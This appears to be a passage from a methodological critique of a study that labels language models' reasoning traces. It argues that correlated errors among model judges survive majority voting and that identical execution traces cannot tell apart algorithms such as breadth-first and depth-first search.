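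Labelling more of models' own text would add less. It could show how often models backtrack or check their work, and on which problems. But the labels describe what a model wrote, and adding more of them wouldn't clarify how that text relates to the model's computation.

Collecting more traces doesn't remove labelling errors that many labels share, either. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If they all misread the same steps, it's still wrong 10% of the time, and more traces only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Yin and colleagues sensibly asked three models to judge each trace three times and sent the uncertain cases to people. But repeated answers from one model are hardly independent, and people would never see cases where all three models were confidently wrong. Human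 labels on a random sample, including cases where the models agree, would help detect these shared errors.

Even perfect execution traces may not identify the algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same trace. In the insertion-sort example, a program that sorted the first two numbers, then the first three from scratch, then the first four, would print the same lists. Breadth-first and depth-first search visit the nodes of an unbranched chain in the same order, so traces from chains can't show which search was used, however many the corpus contains. One tree with two branches, each two steps long, is enough to tell them apart.
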